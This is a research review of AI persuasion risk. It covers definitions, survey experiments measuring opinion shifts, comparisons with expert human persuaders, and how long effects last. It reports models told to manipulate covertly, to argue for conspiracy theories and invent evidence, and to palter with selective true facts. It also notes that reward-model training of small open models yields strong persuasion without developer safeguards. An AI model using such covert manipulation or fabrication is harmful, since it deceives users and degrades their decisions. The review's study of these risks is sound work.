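# AI persuasion and influence: which parts of the risk can be measured

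## What AI persuasion risk is and what it means to quantify it

AI persuasion occurs when an AI system changes what people believe, prefer or do by communicating with them. These systems are mostly large language models, programs that learn to produce language by training on very large amounts of text. Their most familiar form is the chatbot, which can tailor its arguments to the person using it. Hundreds of millions of people encounter AI-generated content every day, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of research on the dangers of general-purpose AI.

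Worries about AI persuasion range from scams and bad health advice to elections, where a campaign or a foreign government might use AI to sway voters cheaply and without being noticed. Researchers have responded mostly with experiments in which volunteers talk to a model and then report their opinions. Whether a shift in those opinions amounts to a risk, and how large that risk is, depends on several further steps and on the meaning of some terms that researchers use in more than one sense.

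### Persuasion, manipulation and influence operations

Persuasion means changing what someone believes, prefers or does by communicating with them. That covers a doctor's advice, a campaign speech and a lie. Some philosophers use the word only for honest argument. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), a review of the field, uses the broad sense because people or models told to change someone's mind tend to mix fair and unfair methods.

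An AI system can persuade people without anyone intending it to. *Artificial Influence* (Burtell and Woodside, 2023) gives the example of Blake Lemoine, an engineer whom Google asked to check whether its LaMDA model used discriminatory language. Lemoine became convinced that the model was sentient, though nobody at Google had wanted it to persuade him of that.

Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving people or bypassing their reasoning, rather than by giving them reasons they can inspect. The most detailed definition for AI comes from *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024), by El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google DeepMind. The paper defines an output as manipulative if it is likely to change someone's beliefs, preferences or behavior by exploiting biases and mental shortcuts or by misrepresenting information,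 in a way that is likely to degrade the person's decision-making. Rational persuasion, by contrast, supplies relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence.

Philosophers disagree about what counts as manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most theories into three families, which treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure, and each has trouble with ordinary examples. Nagging doesn't trick anyone, yet most people would call it manipulative. Graphic pictures of what smoking does to the body work on feelings and may add no information, but few people object to them on that ground.

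A chatbot can make only true statements and leave out everything that counts against its side. Jones and Bergen doubt that any clear line separates such selective argument from fair argument. El-Sayed and colleagues acknowledge a similar difficulty, using the example of a fitness coach who cites good medical evidence and shames the client's body in the same session.

An influence operation is a coordinated, usually covert effort to shape public opinion, often run by or for a state. The term describes an organization and its methods, whereas persuasion and manipulation describe how a message affects its reader. Burtell and Woodside mention both Russia's Internet Research Agency and reports that the Chinese government enlists people to post favorable comments so that it looks more popular than it is. Such an operation may persuade no one. It may also spread sound arguments from accounts that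 hide who runs them, in which case it deceives readers only about who is speaking.

### Why a shift in opinion is not yet a harm

Democratic elections presuppose that people can change each other's minds. Candidates debate to win voters over, and Burtell and Woodside put the cost of political advertising before the 2020 US election at more than $14 billion. El-Sayed and colleagues quote the philosopher Jürgen Habermas's ideal of a debate in which "no force except that of the better argument" counts. Suppose a chatbot gives a voter a good argument for a higher minimum wage and the voter changes sides. An experiment would record the same effect if the argument had rested on an invented statistic.

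Some risk assessments measure whether a model changes people's opinions but not how it does so. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), a technical report on the dangers of leading models, mentions unfair and non-transparent influence in its definition. However, its test compares only a person's opinion before and after the conversation, and it counts a significant shift as "successful persuasion and manipulation". A model that uses accurate evidence to talk someone out of a conspiracy theory therefore gets the same score as a model that talks someone into one.

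A better scheme is available in a Google DeepMind study by Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*. They separate two kinds of harm. Process harm is the wrong that manipulation does to a person's reasoning, whether or not it succeeds. Outcome harm requires that the manipulation change a belief or an action, and that the change go against the person's own interests. (Honest persuasion can end badly too. El-Sayed and colleagues imagine someone whom good evidence persuades to cook a child a nutritious meal, with no way of knowing that the child is allergic to an ingredient.)

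The same study gives some evidence that the size of a shift is a poor guide to how much manipulation was used. Akbulut and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Pro a covert goal in conversations with participants in the UK, the US and India. In one condition they told it to use manipulative tactics, and in the other they told it not to deceive or invent misinformation. In the conversations about public policy, a second language model acting as judge found manipulative cues in 30.3% of responses when the model was told to manipulate and 8.8% when it was not. Yet on that topic the two conditions did not differ significantly in how often participants changed their beliefs or acted on them. Appeals to fear and guilt were correlated with less change, but this result came from an exploratory analysis and should carry less weight.

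### Risk, and what makes a number defensible

Article 3 of the EU's AI Act defines risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity. Both parts are needed because a fraud that costs a few people their savings could be much more likely than a covert campaign that reverses a national election, but far less harmful.

Severity is the harder of the two to quantify. Analysts can measure stolen money in euros, but a voter's right to decide without interference has no obvious unit. *Operationalizing 'Risk' as a Legal and Computational Concept*, a research project on the Act, starts from the tension between the word "risk", which implies quantification, and the fundamental rights that the Act protects, which bring in a qualitative view.

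An estimate of such a risk is defensible if it comes with four things, the first of which is a defined outcome. "The share of registered voters in one state who switch candidates because of a conversation with a chatbot" is a defined outcome, whereas "AI influences elections" is too vague to measure. The choice of outcome can also determine the answer. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) points out that people's ratings of how persuasive a message looks rarely track how much it changes minds.

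Quantifying the risk also requires a counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the intervention. If a campaign would otherwise have bought television advertisements, a chatbot's contribution is only what it adds beyond the effect of those advertisements. Chen and colleagues found that their chatbot clearly moved opinions relative to a video on an unrelated subject, but did no better than a video of a human advocate. Both results are correct because they measure the chatbot's effect against different counterfactuals.

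The number also needs supporting data, so that readers can tell which parts were observed and which were assumed. It needs a stated uncertainty too, because an estimate of ten thousand changed votes could have a plausible range of nine to eleven thousand or of zero to a million.

### The chain from capability to harm

Between a model that argues well and a damaged election lie several steps:

1. A model can persuade: under favorable conditions, its messages change what people think.
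2. Someone deploys it to persuade, or deploys it for another purpose and it persuades by accident.
3. Its messages reach people. The number who encounter them is the reach.
4. Some of those people engage, by reading to the end or by replying. Their share is the take-up.
5. Their opinions shift.
6. The shift lasts until it matters, for instance until polling day.
7. It changes behavior, such as a vote or a donation.
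8. Many such changes together alter an election result, trust in institutions, or affective polarization, which is dislike and distrust of people who support the other political side.

Chen and colleagues build on the political scientist John Zaller's account of persuasion, in which a voter must receive a message before accepting it. Most experiments test only acceptance, because researchers pay people to read a text or hold a conversation. Real campaigns spend heavily to win that attention. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) considers it harder to get people's attention than to persuade them.

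The steps in the chain can be multiplied together up to changed behavior. The number of people who act differently equals the number reached, times the share who engage, times the share of those people who change their opinion, and so on. If one share is very small, the product stays small, however well the model argues. The multiplication is valid only if each share holds for the people who got through the previous step, and a share measured on paid volunteers may not. People who choose to discuss politics with a chatbot may be unusually open to it, or may already agree with it.

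People's opinions also don't always match their behavior. Burtell and Woodside borrow a distinction from the psychologist Carl Hovland and colleagues between an opinion, which is the answer a person usually gives to a question, and an attitude, which is an inclination to approach or avoid something. Surveys mostly record opinions, but attitudes are more closely related to what people do.

At the end of the chain, the total effect isn't simply the sum of the individual effects. Jones and Bergen raise the possibility that if both sides in a campaign use equally good models, their effects may cancel. Effects can also spill over to people who never saw the message, through friends, news coverage or an opponent's response. A message can also have effects its writer didn't intend. Burtell and Woodside recall that Upton Sinclair wrote *The Jungle* to win support for socialism, but the public demanded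 food safety standards instead. Trust might fall even without any successful persuasion, if people hear that fake content is circulating and start to doubt genuine content.

### How an experiment yields an effect size

In a survey experiment, researchers recruit people, usually for pay, and randomly assign them to groups. Some participants talk to a chatbot that argues for a policy. The others form the control group and do something else, such as watch an unrelated video. Randomization makes the groups alike on average in age, party and every other trait, including those nobody measured. The control group's answers therefore stand in for the counterfactual, and the average difference between the groups' answers is the effect size.

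The measured effect depends on what the control group does. In the Google DeepMind study, the control group read information cards that favored one side, so the figures compare the effect of a conversation with that of slanted reading. On health topics the cards were unusually effective, and one version of the model strengthened people's beliefs less often than the cards did. That version may still be able to persuade people about health, because it was compared with cards that were themselves persuasive.

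Even with randomization, the groups differ a little by chance. A 95% confidence interval expresses the resulting uncertainty. If researchers repeated the experiment many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true effect. In the first of Chen and colleagues' experiments, which had 5,198 participants, the chatbot moved the average answer across three five-point questions by 0.363 points, with an interval from about 0.31 to 0.42. The interval accounts only for chance differences between the groups, not for the possibility that online volunteers differ from voters or that people respond differently when nobody is paying them.

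An invented example shows how a persuasion effect is expressed in scale points and in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely answers vary. A thousand people talk to a chatbot about a referendum, and another thousand, the control group, do not. All of them then rate their support from 0 to 100. In the control group, half the people answer 25 and half answer 75. The average is 50 and every answer lies 25 points from it, so the SD is 25. The chatbot group averages 55. The effect is then 5 points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2.8 to 7.2, or 5 ÷ 25 = 0.2 SD. Dividing by the SD lets researchers compare studies that used different scales. If the answers had varied less, with an SD of 10, the same 5 points would have been 0.5 SD.

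An average shift in points or SDs doesn't show how many votes changed. A rise of 5 points, or 0.2 SD, could mean that everyone moved up by 5 points, from 25 to 30 or from 75 to 80. Nobody would have crossed 50, and the vote would be the same as before. The same rise could also mean that one person in ten jumped from 25 to 75 while the rest did not move, in which case the yes side would have gained ten people in every hundred. Even those ten have only stated an intention, and they may not act on it.

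The term "percentage point" adds to the confusion because researchers use it both for one point on a 0–100 scale and for one person in a hundred on a yes/no question. In the example, the first meaning gives 5 and the second gives 0 or 10. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists a 40-point rise in participants' error rate in the same table column as a 16.5-point fall in belief in conspiracy theories, but these figures measure different things and shouldn't be ranked against each other.

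### A partly testable risk

Insurers can price the risk of car accidents from long records of past accidents. A catastrophe that has never happened has no such records, so estimates of its risk rest on argument. The risk from AI persuasion falls between these cases. Researchers can test on thousands of volunteers whether a model shifts opinions, and can repeat the test whenever a new model appears. With more effort, they can also measure some of what follows a shift in opinion. Chen and colleagues questioned participants again after five weeks, and Akbulut and colleagues asked theirs to commit money.

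Nobody can run that kind of test on the last link, because a national election happens once, with scandals, advertisements and news stories all acting at the same time, and there is no identical country without chatbots to compare it with. Ethics also rules out inflicting real harm in an experiment, which Akbulut and colleagues regard as indefensible. They instead measured small, harmless stand-ins for that harm, and they accept that one-to-one chats only partly address the manipulation of groups or whole societies. Estimates for the last link have to come from past elections, models or judgment, and recruiting more volunteers would do little to reduce their uncertainty.

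## How far a conversation with AI moves opinions in survey experiments

Researchers have measured the early steps of this chain, in which a model argues and someone's opinion shifts, far better than the later ones. In the largest experiments, one typed conversation with a recent model moves people's average agreement with a policy by roughly 9 to 13 points on a 0–100 scale. Support for a well-known candidate moves less, while belief in a conspiracy theory can move more, at least among people who were initially unsure about it. These figures come from paid volunteers who answered right after the conversation.

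### The standard design

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, ran the largest set of these experiments, which the journal *Science* published in 2025. They tested 19 models on 707 political issues and counted 76,977 participants, all of them adults in the UK. Each experiment followed the same steps:

1. The participant rated, from 0 to 100, how far they agreed with statements expressing one political opinion.
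2. A computer assigned the participant at random, either to a conversation in which a model would argue for a set position or to a control group that had no persuasive conversation.
3. The participant and the model exchanged messages for at least two turns and at most ten.
4. The participant rated the same statements again.
5. The researchers subtracted the control group's average final rating from the average final rating of the people who had talked to the model.

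People's answers can change between two ratings even if nobody argues with them, and the control group shows by how much. Measuring opinions before the conversation also reduces noise, which narrows the confidence interval.

### What makes a model more persuasive

Hackenburg and colleagues varied the format, the model, its training, its instructions and the information it was given about the participant, so their results show roughly how much each adds to the shift in opinion.

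Conversation persuaded people more than reading did. A 200-word message written by OpenAI's GPT-4o moved readers by 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model moved people by 2.9 points more. For the later GPT-4.5, the message moved readers by 6.9 points and the conversation added 3.6. In two earlier American studies, reported in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025), interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. The two findings may not conflict, because a gap of three points is easy to miss without a very large sample.

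Larger models were slightly more persuasive, with a gain of 1.6 points (95% interval 1.1 to 2.1) for each tenfold increase in training computation. Among models that companies had post-trained with their own methods, size predicted persuasiveness poorly. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved people by 11.8 points, more than GPT-4.5 (10.5) or xAI's Grok-3 (9.1), both of which the researchers believe are considerably larger. It also beat the August 2024 version of GPT-4o by 3.5 points in a direct comparison.

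Those two versions probably differ only in their post-training, the stage after initial training on text when developers shape how a model behaves. The researchers then tried post-training aimed specifically at persuasion. They used 56,283 earlier conversations to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At every turn, the reward model picked the most promising of at least 12 candidate replies. This added 2.3 points to the 7.3 that two freely downloadable Llama models achieved without it, but only about 0.6 points to the companies' own models. Training the Llama models to imitate the most persuasive past conversations did not detectably increase their persuasiveness.

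With the reward model, the smaller Llama (8 billion parameters) persuaded people about as well as the August 2024 GPT-4o. Someone who wants a persuasive chatbot therefore doesn't need access to the largest models and can avoid any safeguards their developers built in.

The model's instructions also affected how far it moved opinions. A model told only to be as persuasive as it could moved people by 8.3 points on average, compared with 10.6 points when it was told to concentrate on facts and evidence. Some techniques with a good reputation in political psychology, including moral reframing (recasting a position in terms of the listener's own values), did worse than simply telling the model to be persuasive.

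Personalization has probably caused more public worry than any of these, especially after the claims about Cambridge Analytica's "microtargeting" of voters in 2016. Hackenburg and colleagues tested it in three ways. They gave the model the participant's starting opinion and reasons, trained models on conversations that included participants' personal details, and trained a reward model to take those details into account. Personalization added an average of 0.43 points (0.22 to 0.64) to the 8.5 points measured without it, and no version added more than one point. Argyle and colleagues also found no clear advantage for tailored messages.

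This is good evidence that a short profile does not make an AI system much more persuasive. It is weaker evidence about an assistant that has read someone's private messages for a year, since the profiles held only an opinion, a written explanation and nine facts such as age and party. The unpersonalized models could also adapt to whatever the participant typed, so the experiment measures what a profile adds to a conversation that is already somewhat personal.

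The researchers estimated that combining the most effective model, training and instructions would move opinions by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average version they tested. Among people who had disagreed at the start, the figures were 26.1 and 15.2.

### Candidates and campaign advertisements

People may hold firmer views about a presidential candidate than about, say, housing policy. In *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned people to talk to a model that advocated for one of the top two candidates in a national election in the US, Canada or Poland. They found significant effects on candidate preference.

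The American experiment had 2,306 participants and ran in late August and early September 2024. A model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her, according to 404 Media's *Scientists are increasingly worried AI will sway elections*. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that the conversations lasted about six minutes and that a chatbot had little effect when it supported the candidate someone already preferred.

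That 3.9 is about a quarter of the 15.2 points by which the average model moved Britons who disagreed with it about a policy. The two studies used different models, countries and questions, so the ratio is only suggestive. But some research on human persuasion has found that people are easier to persuade about things they know less about, which would help explain a larger effect for policies than for presidential candidates. Applying an effect measured on policies to votes for president is therefore likely to overestimate how many votes AI would change.

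A campaign considering a chatbot would also want to know how it compares with an advertisement. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people and two issues: whether illegal immigrants should be eligible for in-state college tuition, and whether to raise the US federal minimum wage to $15 an hour. Their main results measure the share of people who support each policy, rather than points on a scale. Compared with a control group, the chatbots raised support for in-state tuition by 20.3 percentage points, while a 30- to 60-second video of a human advocate raised it by 13.5.

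On the minimum wage, the chatbots raised the share of people opposing the increase by 13.6 percentage points. The comparison with a human is less reliable here because a technical fault replaced the video with a blank page. The researchers instead used the effect of an advertisement from their own 2025 study, reweighted to match the new participants, and estimated it at 5.9 points.

In that earlier study, an older model did no better than the human video, so the newer result suggests that models have improved. However, the researchers counted indifferent people as non-supporters, so someone who went from no opinion to mild agreement counts the same as someone who changed sides. The chatbots also had much more time, writing 614 words over seven turns in the typical conversation, far more than fits in a one-minute video. The figures compare the effect of each format on people who give it their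 attention, and a chatbot conversation requires much more attention than a video.

### AI against human persuaders

Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, combined the studies that had directly compared AI with people. They found seven that met their criteria, with 17,422 participants and 12 separate estimates. On average AI came out ahead by 0.02 SD, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.09, which amounts to a tie. (The 0.02 is the gap between AI and human persuaders. It does not mean that AI had no effect.)

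The tie is an average, and chance does not explain about three quarters of the variation between the estimates behind it. The search for studies ended in May 2025, and several of the studies it found used GPT-3, which was already generations old. Seven of the 12 estimates came from a single written message rather than a conversation. The studies also measured different outcomes, from support for a policy to ratings of how effective a message seemed.

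One of the seven was an early version of *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet and people with a financial incentive tried to influence answers in a quiz. Hölbling and colleagues found that AI did better in conversation once they adjusted for the model and the topic, but they warn against relying on this result. The warning is justified because they estimated the influence of several factors from 12 data points, and the same calculation ranks GPT-3 above GPT-4.

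Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) made a much tougher comparison in *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans*. They matched participants with either an AI system or a human persuader for a live typed conversation, without telling them which. The first three experiments covered ten British policy issues, and the control group chatted with a model about something unrelated to politics.

| Persuader | Number | Preparation | Average shift (points on a 0–100 scale) |
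|---|---|---|---|
| Random lay people | 132 | None | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | Issues seven days ahead | 6.9 |
| Top tenth of a lay tournament | 87 | About 3 hours of practice | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8 hours of paid research, 1.5 hours of practice | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 16 hours of paid preparation, 7 hours of practice | 9.7 |
| AI | 6 models | Instruction to rely on information | About 13 |

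In the first two experiments, none of the 318 estimates for individual human persuaders exceeded the AI average of 13.9 points. The highest was 9.9 points, for a coached debater. The humans scored lower despite several advantages. The tournament began with 1,154 people. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues. The canvassers came from a fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. All but the random lay people competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

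During coaching, the debaters could practice against the AI system that had beaten them, reread their old conversations and see what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they made 54% more checkable claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness rose by only 1.0 point, too little to distinguish from chance.

The researchers then limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed. Its replies had averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters' had averaged 54 words and taken about 95 seconds. Under the limits, the AI wrote about 55 words and took about 92 seconds. Its effect fell by 4.2 points, which left it level with the coached debaters (a difference of 0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6). So at the same length and speed the models argued no better than a well-prepared champion debater, and their earlier advantage came from delivering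 several times as much argument in the same conversation.

This also shows how much the result depends on typed chat. Human persuaders could not paste in prepared text or start typing while they waited for a reply, and Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that the interface may have slowed them down. A campaign worker with a file of ready-made paragraphs would be at less of a disadvantage, and nobody can speak 294 words in a second. The experiments leave little doubt that current models beat experts at persuading strangers by text. They don't show which would be more persuasive on a doorstep, or whether a chatbot could be more persuasive than a trusted friend.

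The tie in the meta-analysis and the clear win in 2026 are compatible. The newer studies used better models and conversations rather than single messages, and the models in the 2026 experiments also had instructions to use the approach that had worked best before. No experiment has varied all of these factors at once, so nobody knows how much of the change each one explains.

### The information-density account

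The handicap test fits an earlier explanation from the 2025 *Science* paper, that AI persuades mainly by making many checkable factual claims. The number of these claims a persuader makes in a conversation is called information density.

In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 experiments, the instructions that produced more claims also produced larger shifts in opinion. Each extra claim was associated with a shift about 0.3 points larger. When told to use information, the March 2025 GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions. The reward model, which only predicted changes of mind, also increased the number of claims where it increased persuasion. Across everything the researchers varied, information density accounted for 44% of the differences in persuasive effect, and for 75% among the companies' own models.

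The 2026 experiments added human persuaders. Slowing and shortening the AI's replies cut its claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Participants' ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned then each fell by about 12 points out of 100, while their ratings of how well it understood them fell by only 7. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasiveness. After adjusting for the number of claims, Hackenburg and colleagues found no clear remaining advantage for AI over human persuaders.

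The 89% figure comes from only 13 averages, and neither study changed the number of claims while holding everything else fixed. The handicap changed the length, speed and number of claims together. The number of claims did predict persuasion better than the number of words, which is some evidence that persuasion isn't just a matter of length. But the researchers can't say why claims would work. Each one might add a little, or a longer list might be more likely to include the argument that a particular person finds convincing. People might also take a long list as a sign of a strong case without weighing the items on it.

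Chen and colleagues' 2026 study used the same information instruction but found no overall benefit. The instruction seemed to help Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose effect rose from 17.4 to 20.3 people in a hundred, but GPT-5's fell from 20.4 to 11.0. The older GPT-4.1 had also done worse with it. The researchers then had a model rate 4,790 conversations for ten persuasion strategies. How far people moved had no detectable relation to heavier use of sources and numbers, and was most strongly related to suggestions to do something, such as signing a petition.

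Those ratings can't establish causation, because a chatbot may suggest a petition when the person already seems convinced. They also score how prominent the evidence was, from 1 to 5, instead of counting claims. The drop for GPT-5 is stronger causal evidence, since the researchers assigned the instructions at random. Information density is still the best available explanation of why some persuaders did better than others in the British experiments, but relying on it to persuade does not work for every model.

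### Truth and falsehood

If people respond to the number of claims, the accuracy of those claims matters a good deal. In the 2025 experiments, an automated fact-checker judged 81% of the models' claims accurate. Its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers. Accuracy tended to fall as persuasiveness rose. Telling the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use information lowered its share of accurate claims from 78% to 62%. In the most persuasive combinations, 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

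The falsehoods may be only a by-product of making so many claims. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a Llama model to use fabricated information, it became no more persuasive. This is a weak test, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. But in a broader comparison, too, more false claims were not associated with more persuasion when the total number of claims was held constant.

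People did not seem to notice inaccurate claims. In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with the participant's impression that the partner had lied or made things up. In the election experiments by Lin and colleagues, models arguing for right-leaning candidates made more false claims than those arguing for left-leaning ones. The political scientists Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai, quoted in Nature Asia (2025), point out that such imbalances appeared even though the models were instructed to be truthful.

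Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested directly whether truth has an advantage in persuasion. Each of 3,996 Americans named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then talked to a model that argued either for it or against it. The researchers had no control group and instead compared each person's belief before and after the conversation, on the grounds that earlier work with this design had found almost no change in people who chatted about something else. Their fact-checks rated about nine in ten of the theories false.

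A version of GPT-4o stripped of its safeguards raised belief in a participant's theory by 13.6 points out of 100 when it argued for the theory, and lowered belief by 12.1 when it argued against it. The ordinary GPT-4o raised belief by 11.9 points and lowered it by 12.9. The difference between the two directions was not statistically significant for either model, so arguing for the truth had no detectable advantage on average. The ordinary model's safeguards had almost no effect, since it tried to promote the theory in 97% of the conversations where it was assigned to. Very large changes in belief were more common when the model argued for the truth. In the first experiment, 16% of people who heard the case against their theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it.

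In a third experiment, the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Its arguments against conspiracy theories lowered belief about as much as before (11.0 points), but its arguments for them now raised belief by only 4.6 points. This was partly because in about 15% of those conversations the model did not argue for the theory, and often argued against it instead. Even when it did argue for the theory, its effect was only 64% of the ordinary model's.

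A model restricted to the truth therefore still misled people by picking suggestive facts and leaving out their context, a practice known as paltering. Even in the most accurate quarter of conversations, where a fact-checker going claim by claim would find little to flag, belief in the theory rose by 5 to 12 points, depending on the experiment.

The subject matter probably explains why these results seem to conflict with the finding that fabrication adds nothing. In an ordinary policy dispute, each side has plenty of facts to cite, so a model gains little by inventing more. A false conspiracy theory has fewer facts to support it, so a ban on falsehoods removes much of what a model could use to argue for it.

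The fourth experiment used four newer models and gave them permission to invent evidence. Three of them argued for the theory as asked. Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief by 23.2 points, Grok 4 by 20.9 and Gemini 3 Pro by 16.1. The more persuasive models made a smaller share of false claims, at 41%, 82% and 89% respectively. GPT-5.2 mostly refused or argued against the theory, and belief fell by 14.0 points among the people who talked to it.

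Costello and colleagues also found that the effect could be reversed. After the first experiment, participants learned that the AI had misled them, and a second conversation rebutted its false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to below its starting level. Outside an experiment, someone using AI to deceive people would not arrange an immediate correction.

### How well the design holds up

Participants who can tell what an experiment is about may give the answer they think the researchers want. Nature Asia notes that participants in the election study knew the AI would try to persuade them. Costello and colleagues reply that earlier research has found such answers to be a minor problem in online experiments. They also point to their fourth experiment, which asked people to write a mock social media post about the theory and say how likely they would be to share it. Three of the four models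 strongly increased belief in a theory when they argued for it, but none significantly increased the share of people willing to publish a post supporting it. If participants had only been trying to please the researchers, they should also have said they were more willing to publish such a post.

That argument has some merit, though sharing a dubious post could embarrass someone in a way that moving a slider can't. Hackenburg and colleagues reply instead that a small part of the effect was still detectable five to ten months later, which shows that some of the change was sincere, but not that all of it was. The gap between human and AI persuaders is more trustworthy than the 13 points themselves, because a participant eager to please would oblige both alike, especially without knowing which was which.

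Giving a rating also requires no sacrifice from the respondent. The 2026 researchers partly addressed this objection with an experiment on real donations, in which AI again outperformed the canvassers.

All seven studies in the meta-analysis and the two large British projects recruited from online panels, whose members sign up to answer surveys for money. Hackenburg and colleagues respond to concerns about who takes part by noting that AI's advantage was significant in 45 of the 49 subgroups they examined. But every subgroup consisted of volunteers, and the researchers accept that people who would never join such a conversation may respond differently.

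Paying participants also secures their attention. In the 2025 experiments, participants could leave after two turns without losing their fee but stayed for seven on average, which Hackenburg and colleagues take as a sign that they found the conversation engaging. That is a reasonable inference about people who have already started a survey. In the 2026 experiments, the typical conversation about policy lasted 14 minutes, and the researchers themselves say such conditions are hard to reproduce elsewhere. All these effect sizes therefore describe only people who engage.

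Nearly all the evidence concerns typed text. *The Sound of Persuasion* is an exception: it had 4,300 people talk by phone with lifelike AI voices that tried to change their views on a political topic. The voices followed the same instructions but were randomly assigned to sound male or female. Overall, male and female voices were equally persuasive, but female voices were less persuasive when they took positions that clashed with gender stereotypes. The experiment compared AI voices only with each other, so it can't show whether speech persuades more than text.

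The choice of issues may matter most. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) used an unusually large set of 707 issues in their *Science* paper, but they screened out topics about individual people and, for one part of the work, picked issues with moderate support so that opinion had room to move. The 2026 experiments on experts used ten issues, and the comparison with advertisements used two. In its second experiment, Chen and colleagues had each chatbot argue against the participant's existing view. Claude Sonnet 4.5 won over 26% of participants when it argued for the liberal side and 12% when it argued for the conservative side. The choice of side changed the result more than the choice of model did. Because the participants in the two cases were different people, the models may be better at liberal arguments or the conservatives on the panel may be easier to move.

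## Whether the shifts last and lead to action

A change of opinion during a survey affects an election only if it lasts until polling day or leads the person to do something. Follow-up surveys suggest that most of a political shift fades within a month, though some lasts much longer. Experiments with real petitions and small sums of money show that chatbots can also get people to act, but the conversations that change opinions most do not reliably produce the most action.

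### How much of the shift remains

In the first of their 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues questioned participants again one month after a conversation with GPT-4o. They found that 36% of the immediate effect remained for conversations about ten policy issues, and 42% for conversations about a much wider set.

Lin and colleagues surveyed their American participants again more than a month after the conversations about Harris and Trump. They estimated that 34% of the change in candidate preference remained (95% interval 23% to 44%). *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on the study, presents this as an answer to critics who expected the shifts to be volatile and inconsequential.

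The figure deserves more caution because of how Lin and colleagues calculated it. They measured how well each person's change during the conversation predicted the same person's change a month later. They preferred this to directly comparing people who had heard the case for Harris with people who had heard the case for Trump because it is more sensitive. It detected persistence in 85% of their simulated scenarios, against 41% for the direct comparison.

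However, the calculation can mistake an error in the first rating for a lasting shift. If someone whose real opinion is 60 carelessly answers 50 at first, then 60 after the conversation and 60 again a month later, it counts a 10-point shift that lasted, although the chatbot changed nothing. The researchers adjusted for the first rating, but that doesn't solve the problem, and their simulations could not reveal it because they assumed the first rating was exact when they ran them. The direct comparison avoids the problem. It put the share of the effect that remained at 26%, but included too few people to distinguish the remaining effect from zero. If 26% to 34% remained, the 3.9 points by which the chatbot had moved likely Trump voters toward Harris would shrink to between 1.0 and 1.3.

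The longest follow-up is in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), the revised report on the contests between AI and expert persuaders. In September 2026 the researchers questioned 2,782 of their participants again, five to ten months after the conversations. Among these people, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. AI kept 14% of its effect and the humans 5%, so AI's effect did not fade faster. There was some reason to expect that it would, since AI's long, rapid replies leave less time to think of counterarguments, and opinions formed with less thought tend to be less durable.

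These figures don't fit a constant rate of decay. If people lost three fifths of the remaining shift every month, about a ten-thousandth of the original shift would be left after ten months. The 14% suggests a quick early loss followed by a much slower one, although the one-month and ten-month figures come from different studies with different models. A single monthly rate is therefore unsuitable for estimating the effect of a long campaign.

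Shifts in other kinds of belief may last longer. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) reported a lasting effect at two months, the longest earlier follow-up. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) tested a dialogue meant to make people readier to accept that they might be wrong. Among 400 participants, the effect was the same size after 14 days as immediately after the dialogue. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) also found no fading after two weeks, but it had only about 50 participants, and the later result was barely significant (p = 0.043) after the researchers removed two outliers. Two weeks is a short test, and neither of the two-week experiments concerned a contested political opinion.

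### Who comes back, and what they have already said

Follow-up surveys cover only the people who return, and about 16% of Lin and colleagues' participants did not. When the researchers assumed that all of them had gone back to their original opinion, the share of the shift that lasted fell from 34% to 25%. The one-month figures from Britain also cover only people who answered both surveys, and about three in ten participants in the contests with experts did not answer the second.

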